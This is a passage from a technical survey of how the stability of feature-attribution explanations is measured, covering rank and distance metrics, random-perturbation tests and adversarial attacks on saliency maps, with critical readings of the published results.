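| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| RBO, $p=0.75$ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A swap at the top of a ranking lowers rho and tau as much as the same swap at the bottom, even though few readers would notice the one at the bottom. One large displacement affects rho more than tau, because rho squares it. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use tau for the ranking in a single explanation and rho for overall trends.

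Doubling all the scores leaves every number in the table at 1, as it does with cosine similarity. But ranks are also unaffected by changes in proportion that preserve the order. If $a$ became (0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0), a prediction that rested on several features would now rest almost entirely on one, yet every measure of order would still be 1, indicating perfect stability.

Near-ties cause the opposite problem. Reversing (0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247) gives a rho and a tau of −1, the lowest possible values, though the L2 distance between the two vectors is only 0.009. In an image, thousands of background pixels may have scores this close together, and their order is mostly noise.

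Mikriukov et al. and Hwang et al. rank features by absolute score, so a change of sign alone does not affect the ranking, just as it does not affect distances between absolute scores.

### The choice of k

For the swap from $a$ to $c$, top-k intersection gives the worst possible score at $k=1$ and the best possible at $k=2$. The value of $k$ matters more than any other setting in these measures, and papers choose it in very different ways.

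The meaning of a score also depends on $k$, because two unrelated rankings of $d$ features share a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ on average. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 227 by 227 image, that is 2 percent. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares the top half of the words in each sentence, so unrelated explanations would score 50 percent on average. The same paper sets negative values of Spearman's rho to zero, which would raise the average for unrelated rankings of a 20-word sentence from 0 to about 0.09.

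Some papers report Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both top sets. If two lists share two of their top three features, the intersection score is 0.67 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.5.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a feature ranking can be trusted. They run a randomised method such as LIME many times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. They then measure how far apart each pair of distributions is, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The method is "k-stable" for the largest $k$ at which every pair among the top $k$ features is at least a chosen threshold apart.

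This bases the length of the list on the evidence, though the threshold is still arbitrary. A low $k$ can also result from features that really are almost equally important, rather than from a flaw in the method. This is why $k$ fell when Conti and colleagues put more features into the same range of true importance. An accurate explanation would present such features as tied.

### When distance and order disagree

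*Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, gives an example that compares an original attribution over six features with two perturbed ones. It shows that the perturbed attribution closer to the original can match its top features less well.

| Attribution | Scores | L2 distance from original | Top-3 intersection | Top-1 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | | | |
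| Closer | (1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.58 | 67% | 100% |
| Farther | (0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |

In a matching image example, the closer map kept 36 percent of the top 50 pixels and the farther one 92 percent. (The caption prints the same symbol for both perturbed maps, but the scores show which is which.)

The tabular example shows that L2 distance and top-3 intersection can disagree, but not that top-3 intersection is right. The two distances are almost equal, and the last column, which the paper does not report, reverses the top-3 result because the farther attribution has a new leading feature.

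The paper gives broader evidence from experiments with two attacks that altered inputs slightly without changing the predicted class. One was designed to push features out of the top $k$, and the other to maximize the squared distance between the attributions. The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top $k$, along with results for R2ET, the paper's training method.

| Dataset | Features compared | Unrelated rankings | Ordinary model, distance attack | Ordinary model, ranking attack | R2ET, ranking attack |
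|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (tabular) | 8 of 18 | 44 | 94.0 | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 8 of 16 | 50 | 99.7 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 50 of 1,024 | 5 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (brain graphs) | 50 of 6,555 | 1 | 81.1 | 45.5 | 71.6 |

On the ADHD data, testing with only the distance attack would have made the top features look much more stable than they were. On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack made little difference. On a set of retinal scans, where the explanations scored internal neurons instead of pixels, the distance attack displaced more top features than the ranking attack in eight of nine models. Large changes in distance and in order can occur together, but one does not reliably indicate the other.

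R2ET is based on the gap between two features' scores, $h(x,i,j)=I_i(x)-I_j(x)$, where $I_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A top feature with a wide lead is hard to overtake. The paper averages this gap along the straight line from an input $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, and then over many perturbed inputs:

$$\Theta(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x+tx',\,i,j\big)\,dt\right].$$

The "ranking thickness" is the average over every pair of one top-$k$ feature and one feature outside the top $k$. Computing it during training would be slow, so R2ET instead rewards wide gaps at the original input and penalises large second derivatives, which measure how fast the gaps can change. This adds two backward passes per training step.

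Thickness predicted how hard an explanation was to attack. On COMPAS, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to displace the first top feature, compared with 0.06 for the size of the second derivatives. R2ET was less consistent and did worse than ordinary training on Bank, though a variant without the second-derivative penalty kept all the top features there.

Like L2 distance, the average gap depends on the scale of the scores. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, starts from a definition that does not depend on scale, the share of the path on which feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$. If the scores moved in a straight line from $a$ to $c$, the first feature would stay ahead of the second for half the path at any scale. Chen and colleagues replaced this share with the average gap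 because a training algorithm cannot follow the gradient of a yes-or-no quantity.

L2 distance and feature rankings can also disagree without an adversarial attack. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same inputs and trained models, changing the sample of background data used to replace absent features. The L2 distance between runs was often small even though the top features had changed, sometimes including the first. In their example of a loan that the model confidently refused, two runs had none of their top three features in common.

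They compared each measure with a random baseline to decide what counts as a large change. For ranks, the baseline randomly disturbs a shared ordering. For L2 distance, it spreads a total score of 0.4 at random over the features, whatever the total in the actual explanation. An explanation with much smaller scores would look stable by L2 distance almost regardless of how the features are ordered, so part of the contrast with ranks may come from the baseline.

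### Ranking regions instead of pixels

Ranking every pixel in an image is fragile and hard to interpret, so *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* ranks regions instead. The study divides each image into visually uniform segments, averages the class activation map (a coarse heat map, such as one from Grad-CAM) within each segment, and ranks the segments. It then compares the rankings before and after adding noise, using rank-biased overlap (RBO) with $p=0.9$.

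The experiment covered six mapping methods, four image classifiers and 1,000 images from each of five datasets. The disturbances included random noise, blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks. The classifiers were three convolutional networks and an early vision transformer, all of them old by now.

The study's argument against distances concerns a normalised L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute changes in the map divided by the size of the change in the image. In one example, the map's important regions changed considerably and RBO was low, but the L1 measure barely changed. In another, the map hardly changed and RBO stayed high, but the L1 measure changed a lot. Two chosen examples can't show how often this mismatch happens. It may also come from the divisor, since the same change in a map gives a higher value when the noise is weaker.

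More original is the study's attempt to penalise maps that never change. It multiplies two quantities:

- Consistency is the median RBO over the images whose predicted class stayed the same.
- Responsiveness is how well RBO distinguishes images whose predicted class changed from those whose class did not, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

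The table gives the scores for ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise and a ResNet50 classifier.

| Method | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.435 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.365 | 0.344 |
| XGradCAM | 0.255 | 0.236 |
| EigenCAM | 0.650 | 0.215 |
| AblationCAM | 0.230 | 0.210 |

Grad-CAM++ came first on every dataset and classifier in the main comparison. In a check on three kinds of disturbance, the leading methods (Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM) kept their order when Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho replaced RBO as the ranking measure.

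However, the formula does not achieve its purpose. A map that is the same for every picture has a consistency of 1. Its RBO does not indicate whether the class changed, so its AUC is 0.5 and its total score is also 0.5. This beats the best score in the main comparison, 0.481 for Grad-CAM++ on the vision transformer. Using $2\cdot\mathrm{AUC}-1$ for responsiveness would give the constant map a score of zero.

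EigenCAM's drop from 0.650 to 0.215 also needs caution. The study attributes it to EigenCAM's maps, which hardly change even when the predicted class does. But the score multiplies AUC by median RBO, and neither can exceed 1, so a score of 0.650 requires an AUC of at least 0.650, meaning the maps did respond to class changes. At medium noise, an AUC of 0.5 or more would imply a median RBO of at most 0.43, and maps that hardly change should have a far higher RBO. The published scores for medium and high noise are also identical to three decimals for every method and type of noise, which is implausible for separate measurements.

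### Small shifts count as large changes

If the highest-scored pixel moves one place to the left, top-1 intersection falls from 1 to 0. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k intersection makes attributions look far more fragile than they are, because it penalizes changes that people would not notice. The R2ET researchers worry instead that a distance misses changes that people would notice.

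Their remedy is to accept near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the top $k$ pixels before and after a perturbation, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. The tolerant versions of top-k intersection are

$$\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

The first is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and the second is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. When $w=0$, both equal ordinary top-k intersection. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each map over the same square windows before ranking the pixels.

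They also choose the top pixels differently. The highest scores are often in one small cluster, so their "diverse" selection takes the highest-scored pixel, excludes its neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has $k$.

The table shows the effect for a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet pictures with random noise, using $k=1{,}000$ and $w=3$ (windows of 7 by 7 pixels). The tolerant columns use the first of the two formulas.

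| Training | Method | Top-k intersection | Tolerant | Tolerant and diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary | Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | Gradient × input | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

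The choice of metric affects which method appears most stable and whether adversarial training appears to help. By ordinary top-k intersection, the plain gradient is the most stable of the three methods on the ordinary model, and adversarial training makes all three less stable. With both modifications to the metric, the plain gradient is the least stable, and adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients slightly more stable.

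Part of the rise is automatic, because a wider window can never lower the score. A thousand windows of 7 by 7 pixels, scattered at random, would cover about 61 percent of a 227 by 227 picture. New top pixels unrelated to the old ones would therefore score about 0.61, compared with 0.02 for ordinary top-k intersection. Clustered pixels cover less, so this baseline is lower for most ordinary maps. The diverse selection spreads its pixels out, which keeps the baseline high and makes its scores of 0.80 to 0.87 much weaker evidence of stability than they seem.

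A comparison of random noise with a targeted attack suggests that tolerance is the more useful of the two ideas. Kamath and colleagues applied both to Integrated Gradients on another ImageNet classifier. Ordinary top-k intersection was low in both cases, at 0.31 for noise and 0.05 for the attack. With tolerance, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.28, so the noise had mostly moved the top pixels a short distance and the attack had moved them much farther. Adding diverse selection narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.87 and 0.73.

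Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of maps for flower pictures. For three pairs, they report that 70, 81 and 94 percent of answers agreed with the tolerant metric. But these percentages include answers from respondents who found the maps dissimilar but thought that both maps, or only the perturbed one, explained the picture. Those answers suggest that the perturbed map was acceptable, not that it was similar to the original.

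Their data also show that rank measures can disagree. Under random noise, Integrated Gradients kept 75 percent of its top 100 pixels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 54 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. But Spearman's rho was lower for the digits (0.53) than for the clothes (0.68). The black background is a likely reason. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and noise then puts those pixels in an arbitrary order. This lowers rho but leaves the top 100 mostly unchanged.

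### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed for comparing pictures, and it treats attribution maps as pictures. For a small window with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$, variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software computes the score for windows across the image and averages the results. Identical maps score 1, and the score can be negative if bright areas in one map are dark in the other.

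Mikriukov and colleagues use rank correlations for tabular data and SSIM for images, because neighbouring pixels are spatially related and table columns are not. SSIM compares local patterns, but unlike the rank correlations, it changes when one map is rescaled. If we treat each map in the running example as a single window and ignore SSIM's constants, SSIM is 0.64 after doubling $a$ and 0.57 after the swap.

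Blank areas are a bigger problem because a window that is empty in both maps leaves only the constants in the SSIM formula and scores exactly 1. Two maps that are blank in the same 90 percent of windows therefore score about 0.9 even if the remaining windows have nothing in common. SSIM will tend to give higher scores to methods that produce sparse maps, and the score can stay high when a small bright spot moves from one object to another.

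### Choosing between size, order and place

The choice of measure depends on how the reader will use the explanation. L2 distance is suitable when the size of a score matters, as it does to an applicant working out the effect of a higher income, provided that the method, model and units stay the same.

If a bank's letter lists the three main reasons for a refusal, the top-3 intersection is the natural measure, since $k$ should match the letter rather than a convention. A change of first reason may matter even when the same three remain, so top-1 intersection or RBO may be worth adding. The gap between the last feature on the list and the next one is also worth checking, because a swap between features with nearly equal attributions is little evidence about the method's stability.

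A stability measure for images should usually test whether the map still highlights the same thing. A radiologist would not mind the highlighted area moving by two pixels, but would mind it moving to the other lung. Ranking regions, or intersecting the top pixels with an allowance for small shifts, suits this better than ranking pixels, if the allowance is small compared with the objects in the image. A larger tolerance window raises the score, so the experimenter should fix its size beforehand and report the score for unrelated maps.

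## Tests with small random changes to the input

The most common stability tests sample inputs near the original, usually at random, and measure the largest or average change in the attribution.

### Lipschitz estimates and sensitivity

Write $A(x)$ for the attribution of an input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change in the attribution by the change in the input and searched for the largest ratio:

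$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|A(x)-A(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

This measure is called the local Lipschitz estimate. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The estimate is local, meaning it compares only nearby inputs, because very different inputs are not expected to have similar explanations.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, left out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change within a radius $r$, and average sensitivity is the mean change over the same neighbourhood:

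$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|\le r}\,\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|.$$

To estimate how much an attribution changes, an experimenter draws some random perturbations $\delta$, computes a new attribution for each altered input, measures its distance from the original, and takes the largest distance or the mean. *NoiseGrad* (2021), for example, randomly shifts each input value by up to 0.2, does this ten times, and takes the largest distance.

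Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a more deliberate search in which the results so far determine which altered input to try next. They let each feature change by up to 0.1 and limited the search to 200 attributions per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Tiny changes mean little for categorical data, so on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they compared each person with similar people among about 600 real test cases.

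Explanations changed a lot even where the model's output barely changed. In one ImageNet example, the classifier gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the perturbation and 0.7307 after it. The two pictures looked the same, but their gradient maps were very different.

The ratio can be misleading for randomised methods such as LIME. If LIME's attributions for the same input differ by 0.05 between two runs, then comparing that input with a copy 0.001 away gives a ratio of about 50, nearly all of it from LIME's sampling. Fixing the random seed reduces this problem.

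### What happens at a kink

The division also matters when the model has kinks. Many neural networks use $\max(0,x)$, or ReLU, which has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Between $x=-0.01$ and $x=0.01$, its gradient attribution changes by 1 and the input by 0.02, so the ratio is 50. For points 0.0002 apart on either side of zero, the ratio is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other.

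The attribution changes by 1 in every case, and the max-sensitivity is also 1. Yeh and colleagues preferred their measure partly because it stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, which makes it easier to estimate by sampling.

An input at distance $h$ from this kink has a true local Lipschitz value of $1/h$ if the kink lies within the search radius. The measure then mostly reflects how close the input is to the kink. A few such inputs can dominate an average over a dataset, so the median is a safer summary.

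### Why a sampled maximum is too low

The largest change in a random sample cannot exceed the true maximum for the neighbourhood, but it may be smaller because the sample contains only some of the inputs. If the attribution changes sharply in 1 percent of the neighbourhood, ten random draws will miss that region 90 percent of the time, and 300 draws will still miss it 5 percent of the time.

For images the shortfall can be far larger. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the attribution responds to only one pattern of changes across these values, in proportion to the pattern's strength. A random perturbation of a given length typically contains that pattern at about 1/388 of full strength, where 388 is the square root of 150,528. The largest change in the attribution over ten random perturbations would then be about half a percent of the true maximum.

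In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) explained a ResNet50's predictions for 50 photographs. They perturbed each photograph 50 times at random and another 50 times by following the model's gradient to lower the score of the predicted class. All the changes were tiny, roughly equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. For plain gradient attributions, the average Lipschitz estimate was 0.64 with the random perturbations and 10.51 with the gradient-guided ones, so the estimate from random sampling was at most about 6 percent of the true value.

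A low sampled maximum is therefore weak evidence of stability, and maxima from different numbers of draws are not comparable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments used shorter searches for LIME and SHAP, which favoured both methods because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum. LIME was still especially unstable, which makes that finding more convincing.

### Averages and the Explanation Reliability Index

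An average does not have this bias. More draws make it more precise but do not push it up.

The perturbation part of the Explanation Reliability Index, called ERI-S, is an average of this kind. Sengupta and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input and average the resulting change in the attribution:

$$\Delta_S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[D(A(x),A(x+\delta))\big].$$

As in the rest of the index, the score is $1/(1+\Delta_S)$. For small noise and L2 distance, $\Delta_S$ is at most about $\sigma\|J\|_F$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the attribution scores with respect to the inputs and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average combines the attribution's response in all directions, while max-sensitivity depends on the worst direction.

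Sengupta and colleagues used 500 noise samples and ten random seeds. Integrated Gradients had an ERI-S of 0.9921 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which corresponds to an average change of 0.008. On recordings of brain activity, it had an ERI-S of 0.50, which corresponds to an average change of 0.9968. The attribution scores may simply be larger on brain data, so this difference does not show that the method is less stable there. Sengupta and colleagues leave images out of their table because the results are not comparable.

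Some of the table's values are also odd. Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and DeepLIFT (a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input) all have changes between 0.994 and 0.998 on all three datasets. One entry for model updates is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. The formula is sound, but the table's numbers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

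Because a constant explanation gets a perfect score on all of these measures, Yeh and colleagues paired max-sensitivity with infidelity, the faithfulness metric. They found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of nearby inputs, could improve both.

### Relative stability

Raw sensitivity also depends on the units of the scores. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* deals with this by dividing each feature's change by its original score, so that a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 counts the same as a drop from 6 to 3. Relative input stability is

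$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{A(x)-A(x')}{A(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The fractions inside the norms are computed separately for each feature, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Two related measures keep the numerator and change the denominator.

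| Measure | Denominator | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input | Larger perturbations |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in the model's internal activations | A different internal route to the same prediction |
| Relative output stability | Change in the raw class scores (logits) | A change in the output, when the model's internals are inaccessible |

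Dividing feature by feature exaggerates changes in scores near zero. Take the attribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.001). If the last score rises to 0.003, the numerator with the L2 norm is 2. If the first score instead falls by half, the numerator is only 0.5. The tiny change in the last score therefore counts four times as much as halving the most important one. If a score is exactly zero, such as the gradient on the flat side of a ReLU, the fraction is undefined. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not prevent these problems, because it applies only to the denominator of the whole ratio.

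The denominator of relative input stability has a similar weakness. A black pixel has the value 0, so any change to it is infinitely large in relative terms. A small change to a nearly black pixel can inflate the denominator and make an unstable explanation look stable. Dividing the change in the attribution by the length of the whole attribution, and the change in the input by the length of the whole input, would avoid most of these problems.

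Relative output stability depends on the scale of the logits because its denominator is not relative. Multiplying all the logits by ten divides the measure by ten, even though the predicted classes and the relative changes in a gradient attribution stay the same.

The experiments used credit, bail and income data, with 100 test cases per dataset and 50 perturbations of each case. They compared seven explanation methods, including a random control. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, by an average margin of 12.7 percent.

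### When the model itself changes

A high score on these tests may come from the model and not from the explanation method. SmoothGrad is a clear example. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad cannot exceed

$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|_{\max}}{2\sigma},$$

where $\|\nabla f\|_{\max}$ is the size of the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $\max(0,x)$ with $\sigma=0.1$, the limit is 5 and the true maximum is about 4. For a function ten times as steep, both are ten times as large, although the method has not changed.

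Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, with different noise mattering in different pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see that noise in the explanation, even if that makes the explanation unstable. But if the goal is to learn about the objects in the pictures, only the features that the model uses consistently are of interest. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation used this way may need to be even more stable than the model.

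Xu-Darme and colleagues tried to build the model's behaviour into the measure. Their local surrogate stability uses the attribution as the slopes of a simple linear model around the input. If $g$ is the logit of the predicted class, this surrogate is

$$E_x(z)=A(x)^\top(z-x)+g(x).$$

They build a second surrogate around the perturbed input $x'$, compare the two predictions at the midpoint $m$ between the inputs, and take the largest value of

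$$\frac{|E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

For $\max(0,x)$, the surrogates at $-0.01$ and $0.01$ both predict 0 at the midpoint. The gradient therefore gets the best possible score, 0, on this pair, although its Lipschitz ratio was 50. A constant attribution of 1 would score 0.5.

The new measure also detected a dummy method in their experiment. Fake-CAM returns the same almost uniform map for every picture, so its Lipschitz estimate was a perfect 0. But its local surrogate stability with random perturbations was 3.70, far worse than the real methods, which scored between 0 and 0.59. A second dummy, whose map always has a bright spot in the middle, scored 0.61, slightly worse than the worst real method.

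But it is doubtful whether local surrogate stability measures stability at all. Writing out the two surrogates gives

$$E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)=\tfrac12\big(A(x)+A(x')\big)^\top(x'-x)-\big(g(x')-g(x)\big).$$

The measure uses only the average of the two attributions, so they can differ by any amount as long as their average correctly predicts the change in the model's output. This makes the measure closer to a test of faithfulness in a small neighbourhood. In the experiment, it ranked the seven real methods in the same order as one of the correctness metrics did.

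Local surrogate stability may fail to distinguish between methods when the perturbations are random. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) applied this measure and the Lipschitz estimate to seven explanation methods for a vision transformer, using photographs of Mexican buildings. The Lipschitz estimates ranged from 1.76 to 13.5. Six of the seven methods had a local surrogate stability between 0.0019 and 0.0021, and Grad-CAM had 0.005. A likely reason is that a random perturbation of a large image is almost at right angles to any attribution map. The attribution term is then close to zero, so the score depends almost entirely on the change in the model's output, which is the same for every method.

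### Choosing inputs by the model's output

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, changed the neighbourhood instead. They count two inputs as similar only if the predicted class has nearly the same logit $F_y$ for both:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(x')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-x'\|_2\le\rho.$$

Output similarity-based robustness is the average L2 distance between the attribution of $x$ and those of such inputs, so lower is better.

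They argue against ordinary noise partly because it often changes the prediction. When they shifted each pixel value of a picture at random by up to 0.05, the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong, and at 0.06 it got about 85 percent wrong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. These rates seem to come from a single CIFAR-10 picture, so they show how abruptly noise can move an input across a class boundary, not how often this happens in general.

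Kiourti and colleagues generate their inputs with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For each picture, they train a new pair on about 1,500 copies of it. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They then compared well-trained networks with networks that had seen the training data only once or twice. Their accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 percent on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 percent on chest X-rays. Mean sensitivity, which they based on nearby examples in the data, ranked the explanation methods differently for the two kinds of network. Integrated Gradients was the least stable method for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most stable for the poorly trained one. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to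 last. Their own measure gave the same order for both networks.

Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that it measures the method independently of the model. That would follow only if a method's stability didn't depend on the model, but the kink example suggests that it does. A gradient is perfectly stable on a linear model and unstable on one with many kinks.

The condition on the output is also weaker than it sounds. The examples use $\delta=5$, and a fall of 5 in one logit divides the odds of that class against any class with an unchanged logit by about 150. The definition allows a fall of at most $\delta$, but the published training formula pushes the generated images towards a fall of at least $\delta$. Even a much smaller $\delta$ would not guarantee that the model reached its output in the same way, as the two loan applicants in the credit model showed.

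### Keeping only pairs with an unchanged prediction

A simpler safeguard is to discard every pair in which the predicted class changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, made this filter a fixed part of their benchmark and reported how many pairs survived it. The benchmark applies five changes to each picture:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
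- a 50 percent increase in brightness
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15
- JPEG compression at quality 40.

For each surviving pair, it computes the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps, Spearman's rho rescaled from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard similarity of the top 100 scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of these three, and higher is better. The experiments covered about 70,000 images, four networks and the explanation methods Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP using gradients.

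The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over the four networks from the detailed figures in the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*.

| Change | Pairs kept | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 55% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Shift | under 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Brightness | under 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
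| Noise | 71% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Grad-CAM ranks first under every change and LIME ranks last. The filter keeps the same pairs for all four methods, so comparing the methods is fair in that respect. Comparing the rows is less fair, because the filter leaves a different set of pictures in each row.

Three of the rows are hardly usable. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low survival rates to black borders, saturated pixels and compression artefacts. But strong noise left 71 percent of predictions unchanged, and it is hard to see why moderate JPEG compression would change almost all of them. Two unrelated predictions among 1,000 classes would agree about 0.1 percent of the time, so a processing error seems more likely than such fragile classifiers. The counts are also inconsistent, since the paper gives 553 as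 the smallest number of surviving pairs in any condition, but 0.1 percent of the 40,000 ImageNet pictures is 40.

The averages in the main paper also warrant caution. Its 63.3 percent survival rate for ImageNet covers only rotation and noise, and would be about 25 percent if it included all five changes. Grad-CAM's overall ImageNet score is 0.72 in the main paper, but the supplement's figures average 0.81.

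Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes disturb attributions more than lighting changes do. The average scores were 0.497 for geometric changes, 0.557 for lighting changes and 0.576 for compression. They acknowledge that the comparison between geometric and lighting changes is mainly one of rotation with noise. That difference is not consistent either, since Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 scored slightly higher under rotation (0.44) than under noise (0.42).

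The benchmark also lowers scores for rotation because it does not rotate the original map to match before comparing it with the rotated image's map. This lowers the scores of blurry Grad-CAM maps less, which accounts for some of their lead.

The rescaling of Spearman's rho makes the rankings of features look more stable than they are. On the new scale, unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. LIME's ImageNet score of 0.58 therefore corresponds to a rho of only 0.16, and the 0.60 for Integrated Gradients to 0.21. A rho of 0.16 means little of the original order survived, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved. Only Grad-CAM's ranking stayed largely intact, with a score of 0.97 on the new scale and 0.93 on the usual one.

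## Worst-case tests and proven bounds

Someone who wants to manipulate an explanation has no reason to perturb the input at random. An attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the attribution furthest while the predicted class stays the same:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(A(x),A(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with the prediction unchanged}.$$

The usual search computes how $D$ responds to each input value, changes every value slightly in the direction that raises $D$, and repeats this a few hundred times. This doesn't work directly on ReLU networks, because their gradients are constant between kinks and so don't show which direction raises $D$. The attacker therefore replaces ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation, softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, and then tests the altered input on the original network.

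Random and worst-case tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose a model has 100 inputs. One method's attribution moves by 1 for any input change of length 1. Another's moves by 5 if the change is in one particular direction, and not at all if it is in any of the 99 perpendicular directions. A random change of length 1 typically moves the second attribution by 0.5, so the second method looks more stable. The worst-case change of that length moves it by 5, which reverses the ranking.

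Published results hint at such a reversal. In Kamath and colleagues' ImageNet test, Integrated Gradients kept fewer of its top pixels under random noise than the plain gradient did. But *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, found Integrated Gradients the hardest of three methods to attack. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

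### Two early attacks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. One attack lowered the total score of the original top pixels, using that total as a smooth substitute for top-k intersection. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third raised the scores in a chosen region, such as a cloud above a truck.

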